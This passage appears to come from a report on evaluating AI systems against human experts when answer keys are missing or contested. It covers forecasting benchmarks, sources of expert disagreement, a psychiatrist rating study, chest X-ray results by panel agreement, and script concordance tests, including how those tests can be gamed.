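*Superforecasters* are people with exceptional records of predicting events. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI systems. In 2024, superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121 and leading models 0.122 to 0.136, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often call for judgement about one-off events.

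The superforecasters' predictions in that comparison date from 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that they and the latest models answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

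The market questions have another weakness, because forecasters are told the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters and Cassi, clearly beat that price. A system that copied the price would have done about as well as either of them.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct contest between professionals and AI bots. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale, a difference far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals in the summer contest still finished ahead of every individual bot. In a separate Metaculus tournament, AI agents held five of the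 top ten places in August (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

The best AI systems are therefore close to the best human forecasters, and these results don't show which are better. The results also provide little evidence about how well either group forecasts distant events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known outcomes are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. Testing a model on past events would avoid the wait for outcomes, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests.

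### Expensive and withheld answers

When the true answer is hard to get, developers often use a substitute that is easier to obtain. The MIT Sloan Management Review article describes an AI tool that classified mammograms as likely cancer or likely benign, and outperformed every expert in its developers' study. The answer key came from a panel of radiologists who had each looked at a single mammogram. In practice, radiologists check such diagnoses against biopsies or, where a biopsy isn't appropriate, compare many images over time and examine the patient. The study therefore measured how well the tool and the experts matched the panel's opinions, which hospitals wouldn't have accepted as diagnoses.

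An evaluator who can't run the full check on every case can run it on a random sample. Existing biopsy results aren't a random sample, because patients usually have a biopsy only if a doctor is already worried. Using those results would bring back the problem with bail, since they would leave out most of the cancers that doctors had missed. Random biopsies of healthy-looking patients would be unethical, so the evaluator would need to follow the sampled patients over the long term instead.

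Some answers are missing because an organization withholds them. Chen and colleagues give the example of employers who could track how accurate and fair their human reviewers are, but prefer not to. An AI system's errors then look alarming because nobody has counted the reviewers' errors.

### Several acceptable answers and contested questions

A question can have several correct answers even when experts don't really disagree. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, asked AI agents to write software that analyzes the movements of flies. On tasks without labeled data, an agent passed if all its results were within a set tolerance of a scientist's. Early versions of the test penalized agents for omitting steps that the scientist had included but the task didn't require. Horstmann and colleagues changed the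 scoring to accept any solution that met the definition of the task. In their checks, they also found bugs in the scientists' programs that peer review had missed.

They suggest, but didn't try, setting the tolerance by how much two scientists' measurements differ. If two competent scientists differ by 4%, failing an agent for a 3% difference would make little sense. But the scientists might differ because one of them made a mistake, so the evaluator would still have to check why they differed.

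On a contested question, a wider tolerance doesn't help. Suppose that in every 1,000 bail cases, system A wrongly releases 30 people and needlessly jails 100, while system B wrongly releases 50 and needlessly jails 50. If both errors are equally bad, B is better, with 100 errors against 130. If a wrongful release is four times as bad as a needless jailing, A is better, with a weighted total of 220 against 250. A is better whenever a wrongful release is more than 2.5 times as bad, and data about defendants can't show whether it is. *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts already use factual predictions of reoffending to reach such value judgements. "Why experts disagree, and how their disagreement limits a score" covers other reasons experts disagree.

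### Measuring only the difference

Chen and colleagues propose to avoid the missing ground truth by measuring only how a new system's risk differs from that of the process it would replace:

marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the existing process.

A negative result favors the new system. Risk here includes performance, safety, fairness, privacy and cost. The comparison uses substitutes that a computer can calculate, on the assumption that nobody can measure these risks against the truth. *Predictability* is how stable a system's answers are when the evaluator repeats or rewords the question. *Capability* includes benchmark scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers. *Interaction dominance* is how well one system does against another in games such as trying to change the other's mind. One system is better overall only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and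 better on at least one.

The Wisconsin trial supports the basic idea because it measured a difference in errors even though neither side's total was known. But it had data on real outcomes for the people released and assigned cases at random. MARIA requires neither, so we need another reason to think its measures track risk.

It also assumes that the existing human process carries an acceptable level of risk. Chen and colleagues admit that people often accept such a process only because it hasn't failed badly or because nothing better is available. The New York evidence shows how weak these reasons can be. Judges there made mistakes in ranking defendants, and the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

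An organization needs this assumption to conclude that a new system is good enough because it is no worse than the old one, or to count agreement with human reviewers as a strength. It doesn't need the assumption to choose between the two systems, since it should prefer the less risky one even if both are poor.

Consistency alone can't show which system is better. Suppose an application deserves 3.5 out of 5. Human reviewers give it 3.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, while an AI system gives it 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The AI system is far more consistent but has a larger average squared error. This error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 0 + 0.64 = 0.64 for the human reviewers and 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 for the AI system.

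Consistency helps when two systems have the same bias. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and releasing defendants in the order it predicted gave better results than the judges did. The algorithm followed the judges' usual practice without their case-to-case variation. But an evaluator who doesn't know the right answers can't tell whether two systems have the same bias.

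A high capability score is better evidence when the test resembles the job, and general benchmarks may not resemble it. Chen and colleagues also treat capability as a possible source of risk, since a more capable system can do more harm if nobody controls it. The same high score could therefore count for or against a system. A system may also win arguments by being persuasive rather than by being right.

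Chen and colleagues describe a case study of an organization that had two people score each application, and a third if the first two scores differed by more than a set amount, such as one point. They tested an AI system as a replacement for one of the first two people. Both the people and the AI gave stable scores, but at systematically different levels, and the AI agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. They give no figures, and the results they describe could mean that the AI was a better reviewer than the people or a worse one.

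MARIA is more useful for deciding which cases to check. When two systems make the same decision, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in their accuracy. If a human process and an AI system disagree on 120 of 1,000 applications, an evaluator only has to find the right answer for those 120, or for a random sample of them. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend reserving limited checks for critical or high-risk cases where people and AI disagree.

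### The value of a research grant

Research funding combines all six difficulties. Suppose a funder wants to know whether an AI system chooses better proposals than its expert panel does. Important results may take a decade to appear. Nobody will see what the rejected proposals would have produced with the money, or what the successful applicants would have done without it. Even finished research takes experts many hours to judge, and the funder may never have compared its panel's past scores with the results. Many different selections of proposals could be equally good. Finally, two panel members may agree that one project will probably improve a treatment slightly and another has a small chance of overturning a theory, yet disagree about which deserves the grant.

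The funder can still learn a good deal by separating the proposals that only the panel would fund from those that only the AI system would fund, and drawing lots within each group to award grants. The funded projects would then be a fair sample of each group. To get some results sooner, the funder could ask the panel and the AI system for the probability that each project will reach a specific goal within two years, then calculate their Brier scores for the funded projects.

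The funder would still have to decide how to weigh a better treatment against a new theory. If the AI system's choices led to more treatments and the panel's led to more new theories, the funder couldn't say who chose better without making that decision.

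## Why experts disagree, and how their disagreement limits a score

Two reviewers can give the same grant proposal different marks for several reasons. One may have misread the budget, or may know that another laboratory tried the method and failed. They may understand "promising" differently. Or they may agree on all the facts, but one prefers safe projects and the other bold ones. An evaluator who sees only the marks can't tell which of these reasons explains the difference.

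### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | What points to it | What averaging does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slips** | A reviewer misreads the budget | The same reviewer gives a different mark on a second reading | Cancels most of them |
| **Unclear question** | "Promising" means "likely to work" to one reviewer and "important" to another | Clearer instructions bring the marks together | Mixes the answers to two questions |
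| **Different information** | One reviewer knows about a failed attempt | The marks converge once reviewers share what they know | Dilutes what the better-informed reviewer knows |
| **Different values or outlooks** | One reviewer prefers safe projects and another prefers bold ones | The marks stay apart, and each reviewer gives consistent reasons | Produces a compromise that depends on who is on the panel |

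Researchers who study *annotators*, the people who label data for AI systems, have drawn up similar lists. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarizes one: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that problems that look alike in the results often need different remedies.

### Telling the causes apart

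Repeat ratings show how much of the disagreement could come from slips. Suppose two experts each have a usual answer to every yes-or-no question but give the opposite answer by mistake 10% of the time. Each will match their own earlier answers 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If their usual answers are the same, they will also match each other 82% of the time. If they match only 60% of the time, their usual answers must also differ on about a third of the questions.

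Slips may explain much of the disagreement in some medical judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In another study, agreement among pathologists on atypia was 48%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that pathologists agree with themselves on these cases hardly more often than with each other. Raters were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. They gave the same rating again in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and were never more than one point off.

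Annotators can also check the reasons for their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled how pairs of sentences were logically related and explained each label, then reviewed their own explanations and one another's. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably found a mistake. A label that is still accepted after the review is more likely to reflect a real difference in interpretation.

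An evaluator can find out whether the question was unclear by rewriting the instructions and seeing if agreement improves. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) did this for *NewsBench*, a test of how well AI systems answer questions about the news. Experts sorted the sources an AI system cited into types such as "scholarly" and "journalistic". Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.74 to 0.82 with the revised guidelines.

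Missing information has a similar effect, because each expert fills the gap with a different guess. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health questions and AI replies, and 186 physicians judged whether the replies met specific criteria. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians had separately sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved, which let Borgohain and Mariathas compare them:

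| Uncertainty in the question | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| **None** | 13.2% |
| **Only medical uncertainty that more context wouldn't resolve** | 13.4% |
| **Missing context or ambiguous wording** | 28.0% |

Physicians can apparently agree on how a reply should handle an open medical question. They disagree much more often when they don't know enough about the patient or what the patient meant. But these two kinds of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain even if the questions included more context.

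Differences in outlook are harder to identify. A rater who is always stricter than the others leaves a clear pattern in the data, but the pattern doesn't show whether the strictness comes from a principle or just a habit, so the evaluator has to ask. The size of the pattern also varies between tasks. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts, but in a case study of language labels in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), stable differences between annotators mattered more than the difficulty of the items.

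### What averaging can cure

Slips are as likely to raise a mark as to lower it, so they tend to cancel out when marks are averaged. If slips typically move one reviewer's mark by 1 point, they move the average of four reviewers' marks by about 0.5 points and the average of sixteen by about 0.25.

Differences in values don't cancel out like this. Suppose reviewers who like bold projects give a proposal 5 out of 5, and reviewers who like safe ones give it 2. A panel of two bold reviewers and one safe one averages 4, and a panel of one bold reviewer and two safe ones averages 3, though no reviewer would have given either mark. A larger panel gives a steadier average, but that average still depends on how common each preference is among reviewers.

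Averaging also works badly when experts have different information. Suppose two doctors both start out thinking that a disease is 50% likely. Each then sees a different test result, which raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The average is 80%. If the tests are independent, a doctor who saw both results would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%.

Sometimes all the experts lack the same information. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied doctors who had to name skin conditions from images and couldn't question the patient or order tests. More doctors or better training can reduce the disagreement that comes from unreliable labeling, but can't supply information that is missing from the image.

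### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) investigated whether disagreement between experts came from error or outlook. They wrote messages like those a person with a mental health problem might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, produced 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes going through the rubric together and practicing on other examples. Afterwards, each gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

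The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| **Boundaries and ethical disclaimers** | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| **Likelihood of harm** | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| **Severity of harm** | 0.186 | −0.001 |
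| **Empathy and validation** | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| **Active listening** | 0.295 | 0.209 |

A negative alpha means that raters disagreed more than chance would predict. Jafari and colleagues describe this as some raters scoring low when another scored high, which can happen without the psychiatrists ranking the replies in opposite orders. A steady gap between raters is enough. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, they differ by 2 points every time. Two ratings drawn at random from the combined pile would differ only half the time, so alpha is negative.

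The boundaries factor, which measured how clearly a reply stated the limits of AI, showed almost exactly this pattern. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A rated 4. In the interviews, C reported giving high marks only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

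Their broader priorities also differed. Expert A worried first about whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never try again. Expert C emphasized that advice suitable for one culture could be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists applied different but reasonable clinical outlooks, and that an average of their ratings represents none of them.

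The study also reports that experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their ratings of replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts differed from the panel's average by 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The gap is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point, and disagreement was marginally higher, at 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. It is still worrying that experts agreed least about some of the most dangerous situations.

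### How much three raters can show

The study had only three raters, all psychiatrists trained in the United States, and only one of them held each outlook. It therefore can't separate the effect of a safety-first outlook from the way Expert A happens to use a five-point scale. Another safety-first psychiatrist might have given ratings like Expert C's. Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur, and say other panels need to repeat the test.

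Nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study can't measure slips. Slips are unlikely to explain 163 out of 170, but they could explain much of the disagreement on other factors. The interviews also came after the ratings, and people can find principles for choices they made by feel.

The harm ratings are hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about what a high score means. It first says that 5 is the best score on every factor, but later takes C's harm scores, which averaged over 4.7, to mean that C saw the most danger. If 5 was best, C thought the replies were safer than the other experts did, which fits less well with the idea that C was consistently demanding.

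A low intraclass correlation can also mean that the replies were very similar. If four capable models all write decent replies, the replies will differ little in quality, and even modest differences between raters will account for most of the variation in the ratings. The psychiatrists' ratings were typically about half a point from their average, a smaller disagreement than a correlation of 0.087 might suggest.

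More raters would make the average more reliable. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* similar raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Averaging three raters' scores raises the study's overall figure from 0.269 to 0.525, and averaging nine would raise it above 0.75, the usual mark for "excellent". The boundaries factor would need about 32 raters to reach that mark. Another panel of 32 would produce similar averages, but A and C would still disagree about what a chatbot must say.

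### Would a better rubric or an adjudicator help?

Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The rubric could have said whether a chatbot has to identify itself as an AI, but Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration or an adjudicator would help. Long discussions might make experts conform, and an adjudicator would have to make someone give up a defensible position.

But a similar panel reached much better agreement with a more detailed rubric. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation on a form with 30 specific items. They had trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Their alpha was 0.77. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes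 an earlier test from the same project, in which clinicians' ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question.

The improvement may not be due to the rubric alone, since the conversations and training also changed. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture could have raised agreement. When clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was one rating of "best practice" and one of "high potential for harm".

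The rubric also settled the question that had divided the psychiatrists, by classing a failure to disclose AI status as "suboptimal", with low potential for harm. Clinicians could therefore agree on that rating whatever they personally thought a chatbot should disclose. This is a legitimate way to run a test, as long as the report says who made the decision and why.

*NewsBench* shows that rules can produce agreement even on politics. Experts who followed a flowchart to decide whether an AI answer was politically neutral reached an alpha of 0.72, though Wilde and colleagues admit that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. Alpha was only 0.39 for judging whether factual claims were supported, which sounds easier. Most of that disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard, such as how much evidence is enough to say that "most states" hold a view. Senior experts gave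 each disputed claim a final label, but a different senior expert might have chosen another.

### The coin-toss model

When experts disagree about the answer key, a competent person can expect a lower score. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing each answer to the toss of a biased coin.

Suppose a panel's majority vote sets the answer key, and another expert from the same profession agrees with the majority on each question with probability *p*. If three of five panel members chose the majority answer, *p* is about 0.6. On *N* questions, the expert's expected score is *pN* points, or an accuracy of *p*.

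On 100 questions with *p* = 0.6, the expected score is 60 and the standard error is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9 points. A score of 80 is about four standard errors higher, and the chance of reaching at least 80 is roughly one in 60,000. With *p* = 0.9, the chance of reaching at least 80 is 99%. The same expert could look mediocre on one test and excellent on another, depending on how much the panels agreed. Someone who answers by tossing a fair coin has an expected score of 50, only ten points below the expert's when *p* = 0.6.

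Medical studies often report F1 instead of accuracy, because most patients in a sample may not have the disease, and a system could score well by always answering "no". F1 ignores correct "no" answers:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

Let *m* be the share of cases that the key marks as positive. Out of *N* cases, the expert correctly identifies *mpN* positives and misses *m*(1 − *p*)*N*. The expert also wrongly marks (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*)*N* negatives as positive. The two kinds of error add up to (1 − *p*)*N*, so

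expected F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*).

For example, suppose 10 of 100 X-rays are positive and *p* = 0.9. The expert finds 9 of the 10, misses 1 and raises 9 false alarms. The expert's F1 score is 18 / (18 + 10) ≈ 0.64, even though the expert agrees with the panel 90% of the time. If half of the X-rays were positive, the same expert would score 0.90.

### Chest X-rays, by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had independently marked each X-ray for several findings, including whether it showed a support device such as a tube or a pacemaker. Their majority view was the answer key. Three other radiologists and several AI models then answered the same questions.

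| Panel's vote | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | GPT-5.1's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy | GPT-5.1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5–0** | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| **4–1** | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| **3–2** | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| **All** | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% | 72% |

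The radiologists had a much higher F1 than the models on images where the panel was unanimous, but the models had a slightly higher F1 where it split 3–2. The models' F1 was about the same on both sets, while the radiologists' was 26 points lower on the harder, split images.

The models' small lead in F1 means little. The radiologists still had higher accuracy. In the key, 58% of the 50 split images were positive, so a program that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of 2 × 0.58 / (0.58 + 1) ≈ 0.73. That is slightly higher than the radiologists' F1 and almost as high as the models'.

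For an enlarged heart, the radiologists' overall F1 score was 0.68 and Gemini 3's was 0.66, which alone might suggest that the model had reached human level. On the unanimous images, however, the radiologists scored 0.70 and the model 0.35. These two scores are less reliable than they look, because only about 6 of the 162 unanimous images were positive. On accuracy, which uses all 162, the radiologists scored 98% and the model 91%.

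Cases that experts disagree on can also make a weaker AI model look better than a stronger one. The older Gemini 2.5 appeared to beat Gemini 3 on images the panel disagreed on, but Gemini 3 did better on those the panel agreed on.

Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of cases and the share of positives in each group. This requires several expert answers per question, which is expensive, but Elangovan and colleagues consider it almost essential when the experts don't score highly. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) instead compares an AI system's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. The section "Using experts' agreement in place of an answer key" covers related approaches.

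Altogether dropping the cases that split the panel would be a mistake, because a hospital may want help with exactly those images. To find out whether a system can help with them, the evaluator needs better evidence than the panel's vote, such as a later scan.

### Is the majority right?

The coin-toss model predicts agreement with the majority, which isn't the same as being right. How much the two differ depends on why the experts disagree.

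Suppose five experts each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, their mistakes are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The majority will be right 84% of the time, but its reliability depends on the vote:

| Vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| **5–0** | 99% |
| **4–1** | 93% |
| **3–2** | 70% |

A system that always gave the correct answer would score only 70% on the 3–2 cases, because 30% of the key's answers to them are wrong. This is another reason to report those cases separately.

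If the experts' mistakes aren't independent, even a unanimous vote can be unreliable. Radiologists who judge from a single mammogram, as in the earlier example, may all miss the same hidden tumor.

When experts disagree about values, there may be no fact for the majority to be right about. Suppose 60% of a profession thinks a chatbot must always identify itself as an AI, and 40% thinks it doesn't have to. A random panel of five will favor the less common view 32% of the time. Two such panels would give opposite answers 43% of the time, even if nobody made a mistake.

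This example also exposes a weakness in the coin-toss model. Elangovan and colleagues say that when *p* is 0.6, both people and machines can expect to score 60%. But a system that always gave the profession's more common view would match a random panel's majority 68% of the time, while a single member of the profession would match it only 54% of the time. Disagreement therefore limits an individual expert's score more than an AI system's, and the system could outscore every expert just by predicting the typical opinion.

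A five-person panel can also overstate *p*, because it can't split more evenly than 3–2. Even if a profession is divided exactly in half, *p* will appear to be at least 0.6. Across many such questions it would average 0.69, although a new expert would match the panel's majority only half the time. The X-ray data showed no sign of this problem. On 3–2 votes about support devices, enlarged hearts and lung opacity, the three extra radiologists matched the majority 62% to 67% of the time.

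### Should experts who disagree move towards each other?

Philosophers have a related dispute about what people should believe when they disagree with an *epistemic peer*, someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. David Christensen's 2007 article "Epistemology of Disagreement" gives the example of two friends, both good at mental arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill. One works out that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely, because neither has any reason apart from the disputed calculation to think the other made the mistake.

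Adam Elga defends a similar position, the *equal weight view*, in "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007). If you favored your own answer whenever you and a peer disagreed, then after many disagreements you would conclude, without checking any answers, that you had been right more often and were the better judge. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that you should give your peer's opinion as much weight as your own.

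Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence makes a disease 20% likely. One doctor reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. Splitting the difference gives 50% regardless of how well each doctor reasoned. In "Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence" (2010), Kelly argues that a peer's disagreement is some evidence of a mistake, but that the original evidence still counts, so the doctor who read it correctly should change their estimate less than the one who misread it.

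The equal weight view supports averaging when raters are peers and disagree about a fact, such as whether an X-ray shows a pacemaker. On Kelly's view, the evaluator should first look at the raters' reasons, because an average gives a careless reading as much weight as a careful one. This is a reason to collect written explanations and have an adjudicator review them. But the adjudicator may also misjudge the evidence, and people who reason badly usually feel as sure as people who reason well. When the evaluator cannot judge the reasons independently, averaging may still be the safer rule.

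Neither side offers much support for averaging the psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries. Elga accepts that people on opposite sides of a moral dispute such as abortion often disagree about so many related questions that they don't regard each other as peers, in which case the equal weight view doesn't require them to compromise. Experts A and C may be in a similar position, since they disagree about what a chatbot owes its users as well as about particular replies. If C gives a reply 2 and A gives it 4, an average of 3 would suggest that the reply is mediocre, which neither of them believes. An evaluator could instead report their ratings separately, or choose one standard and defend the choice.

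## Using experts' agreement in place of an answer key

An evaluator who wants a single score has to turn a panel's different answers into a key. The simplest way is a majority vote, as in the chest X-ray study.

### What a majority vote leaves out

When experts vote on the correct answer, only the winning answer earns credit, so an AI system that agrees with two experts out of five gets the same zero as one whose answer none of them would defend.

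A vote also gives every expert equal weight. Suppose one doctor is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, two others are right on 60%, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right 79% of the time. The evaluator would do better to use only the best doctor's answers, but it is hard to know which doctor that is.

An answer key built by taking the experts' majority answer to each question can contradict itself. Suppose three doctors agree that a patient should have an operation if, and only if, the tumor is malignant and the patient is strong enough for surgery. The first doctor thinks both conditions are met, the second thinks only the first is met, and the third thinks only the second is met. Each condition then has a two-to-one majority, but so does the answer that the patient should not have the operation. The key would record all three majority answers, which together contradict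 the rule the doctors agreed on.

| | Malignant? | Strong enough? | Operate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Doctor B** | yes | no | no |
| **Doctor C** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each doctor's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers can't all be true. An AI system that accepts the first two and draws the obvious conclusion from them will be marked wrong on the third.

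### Panel scoring and the script concordance test

*Panel scoring* gives an answer credit according to how many panel members chose it, which keeps some of the information that a vote discards. Its best-known use is the script concordance test, which medical schools use to assess reasoning under uncertainty. The "script" is the organized knowledge that lets an experienced doctor recognize a disease and predict its course.

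*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives an example question. A 63-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with weakness on her left side. The candidate is considering a brain abscess, then learns that she had dental work a month ago. The candidate rates how this changes the diagnosis on a scale from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0 (no more or less likely) to +2 (certain or almost certain). Other questions ask about a plan, such as a test or treatment, instead of a diagnosis.

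The panel answers the same questions, and

credit = panelists who chose that answer / panelists who chose the most popular answer.

If five of ten panelists choose +1, three choose 0 and two choose +2, those answers earn 1, 0.6 and 0.4 points. The two answers that no panelist chose earn nothing.

Under this rule, experts shouldn't expect to score 100%. A new expert whose answers vary as the panel's do would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76 on this question. Someone who always predicted the most popular answer would get 1.

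The guidelines in *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) treat close agreement with the panel as a sign that the candidate is using the information well. Scores tend to rise with experience, which gives this view some support. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4, compared with 64.9 for a group of students. That gap is small for such a large difference in experience, so a few points on this kind of test can matter.

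### Can a candidate score well by choosing the middle?

Critics have found a way to score well without knowing much medicine. Suppose ten panelists answer three questions:

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question 1** | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Question 2** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Question 3** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

A candidate who answers 0 every time earns 0.6, 1 and 0.6, or 73%. A candidate who knows which way every fact points but overstates it, answering −2, 0 and +2, earns 0.4, 1 and 0.4, or 60%. The middle answer scores well because it is next to the most popular answer whichever way the evidence points.

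In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) reanalyzed results from a real test and found that someone who always chose the midpoint of the answer scale would have outscored most of the candidates. Candidates could also have raised their scores greatly by never choosing the extremes.

That test had a panel of only eight, and Lubarsky and colleagues say an important exam needs at least 15. They repeated the analysis on three tests with larger panels.

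| | Panel members | Average candidate | Always "0" | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiation oncology** | 42 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| **Neurology** | 16 | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| **General surgery** | 21 | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

With these panels, always answering 0 no longer beats the average candidate, and Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that candidates had tried this strategy. But it still scores far higher than guessing, and in radiation oncology it narrowly beats the average medical student, who scored 51.6. Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, points out that a candidate could do better than always answering 0 by answering the few questions they were sure of and choosing 0 for the rest.

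Lubarsky and colleagues suggest limiting the number of questions on which 0 is the panel's most popular answer. In the radiation oncology data, when these made up less than about 7% of the test, always answering 0 scored two standard deviations below the average. But the test then has few questions about recognizing irrelevant facts, which doctors have to do every day. Custers adds that students would soon learn to avoid 0.

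Lineberry and colleagues prefer a three-point scale, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in German-speaking countries. With this scale, people would no longer lose points for how strongly they express a judgement. But it would also raise the scores people could get by guessing. Random answers on the three tests above would have scored between 44% and 54%.

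Changing the scale wouldn't correct the panel's mistakes. If two of ten panelists misread a scan, a candidate who makes the same mistake earns credit. Lineberry and colleagues also object that partial credit makes the key logically inconsistent, because one candidate can earn credit for saying that a fact makes a stroke more likely and another for saying that the same fact makes it less likely.

Defenders of the test reply that experienced doctors interpret the same facts differently, within an acceptable range. Custers accepts this but thinks that popularity is a poor way to find out which answers are acceptable. Panelists don't have to explain their answers, so nobody can tell whether an unpopular one was a mistake or an insight. Custers would use the test for teaching but not for pass/fail exams. Having panelists explain and review their answers, as in *VariErr NLI*, could partly address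 this objection.

### Language models and script concordance

Liam McCoy and colleagues gave the test to ten language models in a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*. They used 750 questions from ten sets of exams and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who are fully qualified. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the study, gives these scores:

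| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| **o3** | 67.8% |
| **GPT-4o** | 63.9% |
| **o1-preview** | 58.2% |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 55.5% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview** | 52.1% |

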